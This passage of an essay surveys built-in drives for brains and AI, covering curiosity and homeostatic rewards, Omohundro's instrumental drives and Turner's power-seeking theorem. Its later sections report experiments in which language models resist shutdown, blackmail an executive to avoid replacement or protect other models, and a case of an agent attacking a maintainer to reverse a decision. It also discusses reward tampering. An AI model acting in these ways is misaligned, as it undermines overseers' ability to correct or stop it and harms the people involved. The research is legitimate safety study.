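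Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A large network with 636,010 adjustable numbers learned to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller one, with 1,973, served as its genome. Every neuron in the large network had a ten-digit binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, and then rebuilt the large one from the small one. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

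By the end, a large network freshly built from its genome recognised 94% of digits with no training of its own. A random network gets 10%, and a fully trained one gets 98%. The genome was 322 times smaller than the network. When the genome was 1,038 times smaller, the new network still recognised 79%. For a simple video game, compressing the network about 3,500 times barely reduced performance.

This shows that compact rules can carry specific abilities, so a small genome does not by itself mean that the cortex starts blank. But the compression factor of 322 is far below 550,000, although Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should compress larger networks more. The digit genome was also very specialised, and a network built from it learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. The procedure also copies what each generation learns back into its genome, which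 biological evolution cannot do.

Byrnes uses the same numbers to argue the opposite. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many ways. He finds it hard to believe that a genome of under a gigabyte specifies each cell's connections, and he notes that genetically identical flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the details of the mixing are random, whatever receives the combined signals has to learn what they mean. This argument is good when applied to the cerebellum and the parts of the cortex with the same kind of cell, but weaker elsewhere, where rules like Zador's could still apply.

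### Whether more than drives is innate

Many psychologists think that people inherit much more than drives and reflexes. Elizabeth Spelke and others who study *core knowledge* hold that infants begin with some grasp of objects, number, places and other agents, and that later learning builds on it. Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists also believe the mind has specialised inherited modules. Some abilities appear very early. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of humans recognising face-like shapes in the womb.

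Byrnes asks three questions about any such finding. The first is whether it is real. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. The second is whether the infant learned the behavior, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds. The third is which part of the brain produces it. The brainstem has its own circuits for vision and movement, so a newborn that turns towards a face may not be using its cortex. Infant rats appear to suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex.

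These are reasonable questions, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any early ability to either experience or the brainstem. Clear evidence against it would be a useful ability that depends on the cortex and that the infant had no chance to learn. The hippocampus, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem, is a borderline case. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that neurons there form a map of space the first time a rat pup explores outside its nest. They consider the tendency to form maps innate and the content of each map learned. Byrnes could accept that description, and perhaps Spelke could too.

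A 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues shows how a small inherited bias could produce something that looks like innate knowledge. The model starts with a simple detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the model can use these events to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so it can then learn to tell where somebody is looking. If infants learn this way, a designer copying them would need to build in the detector but not the concept of a hand, though the designer would need to build in more if Spelke is right.

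Another objection is that the theory revives the *triune brain*, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed and Carl Sagan popularised. MacLean held that evolution started with a "reptilian" core, then added a "limbic" layer for emotion and finally a "new" cortex for reason. Biologists have rejected this history because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three.

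Byrnes agrees that the triune brain model is wrong and admits that his own model resembles it. He replies that he divides the brain by how its parts work and that both of his subsystems are ancient. Even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body, which receives teaching signals from about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Chen and Macosko add that the steering subsystem includes compassion and curiosity along with "base" urges.

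This deals with the evolutionary objection, but the boundary may not be as sharp as Byrnes suggests, and he has already moved it once. He used to assign the whole forebrain region containing the cortex and striatum to the learning subsystem. In 2024 he excluded the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum, because parts of it seem to work more like an extension of the brainstem.

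## How instincts could be built into a machine

If Byrnes's picture of the brain is right, an engineer would need to build a system that learns and a set of fixed signals to teach it. Turing had already divided the work in a similar way, into a child machine and its education. He did not expect the first child machine to be much good, and he compared the search for a better one to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to the genes, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped this would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

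In the simplest child machine, the only fixed part is the rule that rewards strengthen behaviour and punishments weaken it. The teacher decides everything else, including what deserves a reward, so the machine learns only while somebody is there to judge it.

Turing also sketched a more elaborate machine with something closer to an instinct. It stores statements, including commands, and carries out a command as soon as it classes it as well established. If the machine already accepts that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher tells it to do its homework, it starts the homework without needing a reward. This built-in obedience is only as reliable as the machine's beliefs about who the teacher is and what the teacher said.

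Animals mostly grow up without a teacher to reward them, so their rewards have to come from inside. Researchers have tried several ways of writing an internal rule that generates rewards for a machine.

### Hunger as a reward function

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on close to the levels it needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn it into a reward function. The designer specifies a set point for each need, which is its ideal level, and a formula for the deviation D, which measures how far the agent is from its set points. The reward for any event is the amount by which D falls:

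reward = D(before) − D(after)

Let D be the squared distance from a set point of 10, and give the agent three units of food:

- At level 6, D is 16. The food raises the level to 9, where D is 1, so the reward is +15.
- At level 9, D is 1. The food raises the level to 12, where D is 4, so the reward is −3.

The same meal strongly rewards a hungry agent and mildly punishes one that is nearly full, even without a rule against overeating.

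One unmet need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose D is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the distances. This still equals the squared distance when only one need is off its set point. But if the agent is also four units short of water, the meal that earned +15 at level 6 earns about 6.6. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar patterns in animals, such as hunger reducing interest in sex.

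The agent has to learn how to stay near its set points, and it can learn to act before a disturbance arrives. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and always presented the same cue first. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the drop. When the cue came without the injection on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response.

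Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation over time, provided that it values later rewards less than earlier ones. For example, an agent that nearly starves, dropping from level 9 to level 2, loses 63 points and regains them when it eats its way back up. If it values later rewards as much as earlier ones, its net loss is zero. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10% and the agent recovers one step later, its net loss is 6.3 points.

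This kind of reward fails when the agent misjudges what an event does for it. Digestion is too slow for an animal to learn from it which action got the food, so animals estimate the benefit from taste and smell. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals will work for saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories. The explanation also fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest in a key that sent the same amount straight to the stomach.

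A robot could avoid the saccharin mistake by measuring its battery directly, but then anything that changes the reading earns a reward. If the robot could easily reset its own gauge, it would collect the reward without charging the battery or doing the job meant to earn the charge. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) cites work on when an agent would have reason to tamper with its reward in this way and how to design against it.

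*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that homeostatic theories leave the set points and the formula to evolution. In a machine, an engineer has to choose them. That is easy enough for a battery, but it's hard to say what the set point for friendship would be, or what sensor would measure it.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

A homeostatic agent that has everything it needs earns nothing by exploring, whereas young animals explore a great deal. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for encountering things it can't yet predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, made a version of this work on video-game images. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. Another predicts the next features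 from the present ones and the agent's action. The reward is the prediction error:

reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The double bars stand for distance, and η (eta) sets how much curiosity counts. Suppose there are two features, the prediction is (3, 1), and the actual result is (3, 4). The squared distance is 9, so if η is 0.2, the reward is 0.9. With practice the prediction improves to (3, 3.5), the reward drops to 0.025, and the agent does better by going somewhere new.

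The designer therefore specifies only that surprise is good, and the agent learns both a model of its world and a habit of going where the model predicts poorly. The choice of features matters because most of what changes in an image is irrelevant. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in a breeze, so an agent that tried to predict every pixel would keep being surprised and could stare at the tree forever. Pathak and colleagues instead trained the features to help identify which action the agent had taken between two successive images. The leaves' movement doesn't help with this task, so the features tend to leave it out.

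In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Although the agents never saw the score, those using features of the kind just described outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so a curious agent scores points as it seeks new patterns. It also tries to stay alive, because dying returns it to an opening screen it has seen many times.

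In some games, agents driven by curiosity did worse than agents acting at random. Burda and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the successes, because game designers deliberately put new sights where they want the player to go, and the natural world has no such designer.

The researchers deliberately produced their clearest failure in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Every switch was a surprise, and learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward. Features that ignore leaves don't solve this, because the agent's own action changes the channel. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reproduces the problem in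 a tiny simulated world, where a strong enough curiosity reward reliably made the agent watch television and leave the real reward uncollected.

Recent fixes reward the agent only for prediction error that it can reduce by learning. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train an extra network to estimate how much error will remain once the agent has learned all it can, and subtract that from the present error. If the television's error will always be 8, the agent gets no reward for watching it. An unfamiliar room with an error of 5 that could fall to 1 gives a reward of 4. The extra network can learn quickly because judging how predictable something is tends to be easier than predicting it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, citing evidence that people track their own learning progress when they explore.

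Bhaskara and Wang tested their method in a deliberately simple grid world, where it beat the older curiosity rewards. Even a perfect version would not solve a problem that Byrnes raises, which is that a learnable pattern can still be useless. He imagines an AI that forever finds deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people and technology. Combining several drives may help, since *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some internal rewards offset one another's weaknesses. For example, an agent that also gets hungry will eventually have to leave the television to find food.

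### Letting a search choose the reward

Evolution did not write down a reward function and then check it. Animals with better rewards left more offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, copied this process on a computer:

1. The designer specifies a measure of fitness, a range of environments and a set of candidate reward functions.
2. For each candidate, an agent lives out a simulated life in each environment and learns from that reward alone.
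3. The computer adds up the fitness each agent achieved, which the agents themselves never see.
4. The candidate with the highest average fitness wins.

In one test, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the amount of time it spends not hungry. Thirst doesn't count against its fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. The search found that a reward that also made thirst unpleasant worked better than one that only gave the agent a point whenever it wasn't hungry. An agent with unlimited time could discover for itself that drinking leads to eating, but one with a short life does better if it wants water from the start.

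This helps to explain why animals have so many separate drives when natural selection only "scores" reproduction. A drive is a shortcut for a learner that hasn't time to work everything out, so a better learner may need fewer of them. (That would be one reason to expect a very capable AI to manage with a simpler reward than a mouse.)

The main practical weakness is the amount of computation required. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the search that Singh and colleagues used was nearly exhaustive and very slow. Testing each candidate reward function requires whole lifetimes of learning, which is practical on a small grid but not for a model that takes months to train. Newer methods search more selectively. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model receives the program code of the two best reward functions so far, combines their parts and makes small changes. This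 is close to Turing's suggestion that an experimenter need not rely on random mutations.

A search also can't protect against dangers that its test environments lack. For example, if no test environment has a gauge that agents can reset, the search can't reject a reward that would lead them to reset one. The designer also still has to specify fitness, whereas reproduction determines it for animals. If an AI is supposed to do research or look after people, writing a correct measure of fitness may be just as hard as writing the reward.

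### Fixed costs in LeCun's architecture

In the methods above, the built-in part evaluates what has already happened. Yann LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture in which it also evaluates plans. The agent has a learned model of the world, a component that proposes actions, and a cost module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the module's output as a single number representing the agent's predicted discomfort. The module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training doesn't change it, and it covers harms such as damage to the agent or violations of built-in rules of behaviour. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

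To decide what to do, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one. The cost module scores these states. The agent then adjusts the sequence to minimize the total cost and carries out the first action. With practice, it can train a faster component to produce the same actions without planning, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking about it.

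A fixed cost has an advantage over an ordinary reward because it applies anew to every plan. A reward affects behaviour only through training, so a trained agent may keep doing something after it stops being a good idea.

But the cost module can only score what it can detect, and the world model represents predicted states in a learned code. A designer can easily attach a cost to a force sensor reading, but to attach one to "somebody is suffering", the designer needs to know which pattern in that code means suffering. This is the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes thinks the architecture might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solves the hard problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost.

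### Three kinds of built-in drive

Byrnes sorts everything a designer could put into a machine's steering subsystem into three categories.

- *Drives that general intelligence may need.* His main candidate is curiosity. Another is a tendency to pay attention to people and language, which would keep a curious system away from the clouds.
- *Other drives that humans happen to have.* These include hunger, disgust, fear of spiders and the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and loyalty.
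- *Drives that no animal has.* A programmer could reward an AI for raising a bank balance or inventing a better solar cell.

He puts the social instincts in the middle category because some people with very unusual social instincts are still highly intelligent. High-functioning sociopaths can understand science, make elaborate plans and explain what honour requires, even though they don't care about honour.

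He expects AI to have thoroughly non-human motives by default, because of what developers will choose to build in. They will add whatever intelligence requires, since otherwise the system won't work. They will probably leave out the social instincts, because nobody knows exactly how the brain produces them and a machine can be impressive without them. And they will add drives of the third kind, because these are easy to write and do what the developer wants, at least at first. For example, anyone who uses reinforcement learning to build a money-making AI will write a reward function that involves money.

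The qualification "to begin with" is important. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game learned to drive in circles, on fire, hitting the same targets for points. The programmers could turn it off and change the reward. The bank-balance AI would behave well until it became capable enough to find options such as hacking the bank. Byrnes fears that a still more capable system would foresee the programmers' correction and plan around it.

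I find no serious gap in the argument as it applies to the kind of AI he has in mind, which learns nearly everything from its own experience and rewards.

It applies less well to language models, because their developers care a great deal about whether people like using them, and because the models pick up human manners from text before they are trained with rewards.

### Instincts for caring about people

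If machines don't care about people by default, developers could try to build that care in. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued for this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He thinks attempts to keep AI submissive will fail once it is more intelligent than people. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts.

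Hinton said he did not know how to do this, so at present nobody can specify the reward. He answered the worry that a very capable AI would remove the instinct by saying that a mother who could switch off her love for her child mostly wouldn't want to, because she doesn't want the child to come to harm. This answer is good if the AI cares about people, but much weaker if the AI cares about something that only coincides with people's welfare during training. Parental instincts in nature fail in this way. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's gaping mouth and calls trigger the feeding. Another problem is that mothers overrule babies all the time, and most adults would not want to live like that.

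LeCun replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. He would hard-wire AI so that it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails. The most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over. Engineers could probably specify the simple ones using a sensor and a minimum distance. Empathy is harder to specify because of the grounding problem, and submission requires the machine to identify whose orders count and interpret them correctly, much like the obedience of Turing's homework machine.

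Making the guardrails unchangeable protects them from further training, but a planner can still exploit their errors. It looks for the actions it predicts will score best under the guardrails' formula, and the more possibilities it can search, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because the formula is wrong. A household robot with a crude measure of human distress might learn to comfort people, while a much more capable one might find that keeping them sedated also lowers measured distress.

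Byrnes has the most detailed proposal, which combines two rewards based on the social circuits he thinks humans have. The first is a reward for sympathy, which makes other people's pleasure feel good and their distress feel bad. He expects this reward to be dangerous on its own, since a powerful AI that wanted people to feel good might put everyone on a heroin drip. The second is a reward for approval, which makes it pleasant when people think well of you. He argues that in humans this grows into respect for what other people want and pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching. But an AI that wanted only approval could get it by flattery and deceit.

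So the plan depends on a balance between the two, and Byrnes doesn't know where it lies. The fixed part of the machine would also need to detect human feelings in the learned part. He leans towards doing this with interpretability, a set of techniques for working out what a network's internal activity represents. The readings would have to stay accurate as the machine kept learning, a problem he has not solved.

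He also considers how greater capability could affect an AI's behaviour. People may behave well partly because they might get caught, and a vastly superior AI would face almost no such risk. He points out that people also take pride in living up to the standards of someone who could never catch them, such as a fictional hero. He currently thinks such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the designer sets them up correctly. He expects his favourite plan to fail, but prefers it because the alternatives look worse to him.

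None of these three proposals includes a trained system. The nearest experimental evidence comes from work on simpler drives, and it isn't encouraging. A curious agent can leave a real reward uncollected to watch television, so a designer would need a good reason to think that a sympathetic agent wouldn't have a similar weakness.

### Whether a machine needs instincts at all

Language models have become very capable without hunger, fear or a curiosity reward like the one in Pathak and colleagues' formula. They learn from human text, then earn rewards for things like correct answers, programs that pass their tests and replies that people prefer.

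Their success at programming and mathematics is strong evidence that expert ability doesn't require animal-like drives, but it doesn't show that a machine can do without any built-in goals. The later stages of training use a reward function, which belongs to Byrnes's third category because no animal has an innate drive to write programs that pass tests. He adds that if you set the reward to zero in a game-playing program like DeepMind's MuZero, which learns from its own play, it will make random moves forever.

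The usual reply is that language models can learn from the products of human instincts. People write mathematics papers because they are curious or ambitious, or want to impress a colleague. A model trained on those papers gets the results of their exploration without needing such motives itself. It also avoids the noisy television problem, because people find static boring and rarely write about it at length. Similarly, a model can learn to sound considerate from the writing of millions of considerate people, without any circuit that makes another person's distress feel bad.

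This seems right as an account of where the models' abilities came from. Byrnes also concludes that imitation limits them. Human societies developed language, science and a world economy from nothing, and he doubts that any number of today's language models could do the same, or get far beyond what people already understand. The proofs of 2026 count against a strong version of this claim, because no human text contained them. But they don't show whether language models could build a whole new field over decades without people to choose the problems.

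DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go without animal drives or human examples. It played only against itself, with a reward for winning, and became far stronger than any human. But a game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of rounds. Scientific research has few such clear measures of success, and a system in an unfamiliar field may go a long time without any reward. The agents in the nine-room maze faced this problem. Those with curiosity found the goal regularly, while those without it never did.

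Whether language models already have some curiosity depends on the definition. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) finds four ingredients in earlier research on curiosity: a part that learns to predict the environment, updates to that part during the interaction, a reward for improved predictions, and actions chosen to earn that reward. A model whose connections stay fixed while people use it lacks the second ingredient, unless the notes in its working text count as updates. Producing a hundred different answers and picking the best doesn't count as curiosity under this definition.

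Byrnes thinks an inborn curiosity drive matters mainly early on, when a system knows nothing. Once the system knows a good deal about the world, it can work out that gathering information helps with almost any task, so it will look for information without the drive. Language models know a good deal before they receive their first reward, so they may be able to skip the stage at which animals need the instinct.

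## Drives that machines acquire without being given them

A well-informed system may look for information without inborn curiosity, and it may likewise try to stay switched on without an inborn fear of death. It needs no reward for surviving if it can predict that being switched off would keep it from finishing its work.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned this thought into a general theory, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would try to protect itself, gather resources, keep its goals unchanged and improve itself. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They involve no feelings. In this argument, a machine "wants" to survive only in the sense that it chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal, and surviving serves that goal.

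### How one goal leads to several drives

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it wins 10 games a day and values every win over the next 1,000 days equally. If nobody interferes, its expected total is 10,000 wins.

- *Survival.* Its owner plans to switch it off after 100 days, which would leave it with 1,000 wins. If it spends one day disabling the switch, it gets 9,990.
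- *Keeping the goal.* Somebody offers to reprogram it so that it spends half its time on draughts. Afterwards it would be happy with the change, but the robot making the choice counts only chess, and by that count it loses 5,000 wins.
- *Resources.* A faster processor would raise its wins to 12 a day. Even if it has to stop playing for 20 days to get one, it ends up with 11,760.
- *Self-improvement.* A better method of searching for moves works in the same way as the processor. The robot pays for it once and benefits every day afterwards.

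The goal includes nothing about survival or processors. It also includes no reason to avoid stealing the processor or hurting the owner, which is why Omohundro thought a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous.

The result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If its goal covers only today's games, spending the day on the switch loses it 10 wins and gains it nothing. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, includes this condition in his version of the argument, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that a few intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he notes that most adults file tax returns but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

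Bostrom also thinks that, for software, keeping the same goal matters more than survival. If an exact copy replaces the chess robot, the copy will keep winning, so the original's goal is still met. He lists exceptions too. An agent might change its own goals to make itself trustworthy to a business partner, for instance. Extra intelligence may also not be worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A modest goal isn't always a safeguard, though. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to recount them, as long as no other action would serve that goal better.

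### What Turner's theorem shows

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their proof applies to a simplified kind of world called a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

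Suppose an agent can end up in any one of four states and stay there, and one of the four is "off". It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned, one to each state, in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best to avoid shutdown. Although nobody chose the rewards with survival in mind, the agent usually avoids shutdown because being off is only one outcome, while staying on leaves three others available.

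The theorem generalises this count to any reward function by considering every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. If the final outcomes available by staying on include a matching copy of those available after shutdown, at least as many shuffles favour staying on as favour shutting down. If staying on also offers further outcomes, more shuffles usually favour staying on. In Pac-Man, for example, the player can die at once or go on to reach thousands of other outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound for one small world from half of the shuffles to three quarters, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

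This result applies only in a limited way to trained systems because it assumes that the agent is optimal and sees the whole state of a finite world. Real systems rarely meet either condition, though *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies.

The method of counting is a bigger problem. "Most" reward functions means most shuffles, each counted once, but developers don't choose a reward function at random, and they change it if the system misbehaves. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it may still be hard to find rewards without bad incentives. A system trained on a reward also need not end up trying to maximise it.

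So the theorem shows that a machine could avoid shutdown without having a human-like instinct to do so. It doesn't show how likely a particular company's training is to produce a machine that avoids shutdown.

### Whether somebody has to build it in

LeCun thinks a machine will try to preserve itself only if somebody builds that in. Animals try to stay alive because evolution favoured the ones that did, and machines have no such history. Turner and colleagues name him and Zador among those who suspect that worries about power-seeking AI come from imagining machines as people.

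This disagreement is partly about what "self-preservation" means. LeCun is right that a machine needn't have anything like a fear of death, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require fear. The agent in LeCun's own architecture searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot applies to it too, unless its hard-wired costs make it accept shutdown. In that case, somebody has "explicitly counteracted" the drive, as Omohundro recommended.

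The curious Atari agents learned to stay alive without any reward for surviving, which counts against a strict form of LeCun's claim. But they learned this by dying many times, whereas Omohundro expects an advanced system to recognize the value of survival beforehand.

Testing the two views would require a capable planner that had never been rewarded for surviving or read a human story about death. Researchers would put it in an unfamiliar situation where it could stop people from using its off switch. If Omohundro is right, it should do so only when being turned off would interfere with its goal, whereas if LeCun is right, it should ignore the switch in either case.

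Language models can't provide a clean version of this test because their training text is full of people, and fictional robots, who don't want to die. When a language model resists shutdown, there are at least three possible explanations:

- *Goal-directed reasoning.* The model works out that it can't complete its task if it is off. The resistance should then stop when the task is complete.
- *Imitation.* The model behaves as a character in its training text would. The resistance should then depend on how the scene is described, and could appear even when the model has no task.
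- *Unclear instructions.* The model has two orders that conflict and picks the wrong one. The resistance should then stop when somebody says which order comes first.

### What language models do in experiments

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control simulated creatures on a 30-by-30 grid. A creature uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put, gains 50 when it reaches food, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The models receive an explanation of these rules but no instruction to survive.

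In the harshest version, two creatures start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" was added, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

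These percentages are less precise than they look. All of them are multiples of one sixth, and the spread of the results also fits six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks in six trials to one in six. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

In another test, the models were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight always complied. When the path crossed poison that would kill the creature "soon", compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time, which doesn't fit a survival instinct that simply grows with capability.

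Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed survival habits from human text, and imitation seems the best explanation for the attacks. The creatures had no task that surviving would help them complete, and the instructions asked each model to describe its "thoughts and feelings". The treasure test is harder to interpret. A creature that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure, so a model might refuse for the sake of the task.

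The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In each test, a model works on simple problems and learns partway through that the computer is about to shut it down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown so they could finish. The rate of interference varied greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instructions.

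A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the test to find out why. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as compliant only if it went straight on and asked:

| What the model was told | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| That it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
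| That allowing a shutdown overrides every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance, because a model that paused to save its work also counted as non-compliant. In each of the last three versions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs. Gemini's written reasoning often included the suspicion that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

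This is good evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override a clear order, but weaker evidence against goal-directed reasoning. A model that resists only while its task is unfinished behaves as Omohundro would predict, and a clear order may work by giving the model a different goal. The experiment does show that people could still make their orders take priority over the task by saying so. DeepMind's team didn't claim that its wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's clarified instructions had reduced the resistance without ending it.

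Later work suggests that unclear instructions don't fully explain this behavior. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were biased against their own replacement, and that some of this bias remained even when the instructions explicitly told them to accept being replaced. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect *other* models from shutdown, which is hard to explain as a way of finishing their own tasks. The researchers suggested that the models may have picked up the human habit of protecting others, or a general reluctance to cause harm.

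In 2025 Anthropic found that models in a simulated company would blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, sometimes even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their priorities. Independent researchers later tested newer models in these scenarios and in others about leaking secrets and letting someone die, taking ten samples for each combination of model and conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved. Gemini 3.0 Pro misbehaved most, often treating the scenario as a puzzle, but did so much less when its instructions strictly ranked its goals. Claude usually recognised that it was in a test, so its results may not show how it would behave outside one.

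At least one case comes from outside the laboratory. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent's survival wasn't at stake, but pressuring someone who blocks a goal is the kind of intermediate aim Omohundro had in mind.

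Each of the three explanations therefore fits some of the results. None of the experiments establishes that a model has a wish to survive that persists from one task to the next, and such a wish would matter most for the question of successors.

### Whether an AI would want to build its successor

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any goal would give a system reason to improve its own methods, because it would perform better forever after. The system would be careful to study itself in detail first, because a change that subtly altered its goals would also last forever. He thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, since a machine with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might build a second machine to do the improved work.

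Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a system with many copies or helpers would usually still protect itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of theirs. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, uses much the same doubt to argue that an AI would not want to improve itself, because a more capable AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

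Suppose a company trains an AI by rewarding it for making paperclips. During training, the AI makes them by bending wire, and it comes to value bending wire. The company then trains a more capable successor with exactly the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The same reward has produced two different goals. The successor is an improvement by the company's measure, but to the first AI it is a powerful rival that will take its wire.

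Salib cites an actual case of this, in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, as if it had learned to value the keys themselves.

To avoid the danger, an AI would have to make sure its successor shared its goals, and human researchers haven't solved that problem for the AI they build. Salib thinks noticing the danger is easier than improving AI, which is easier than making the improved AI share your goals. So he predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", until somebody solves the last problem.

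Whether an AI gains by building a successor depends on how much more the successor would achieve and how likely it is to share the AI's goal. Suppose the present AI would achieve 10 units of whatever it values, a successor with the same goal would achieve 30, and one with a different goal would achieve none. The AI can then expect to gain by building the successor if the chance of a shared goal is better than one in three. If a successor that shares the goal would achieve only 15, the chance has to be better than two in three. Omohundro's argument is therefore strongest when the expected improvement is large, and Salib's when it is small or the outcome is hard to control.

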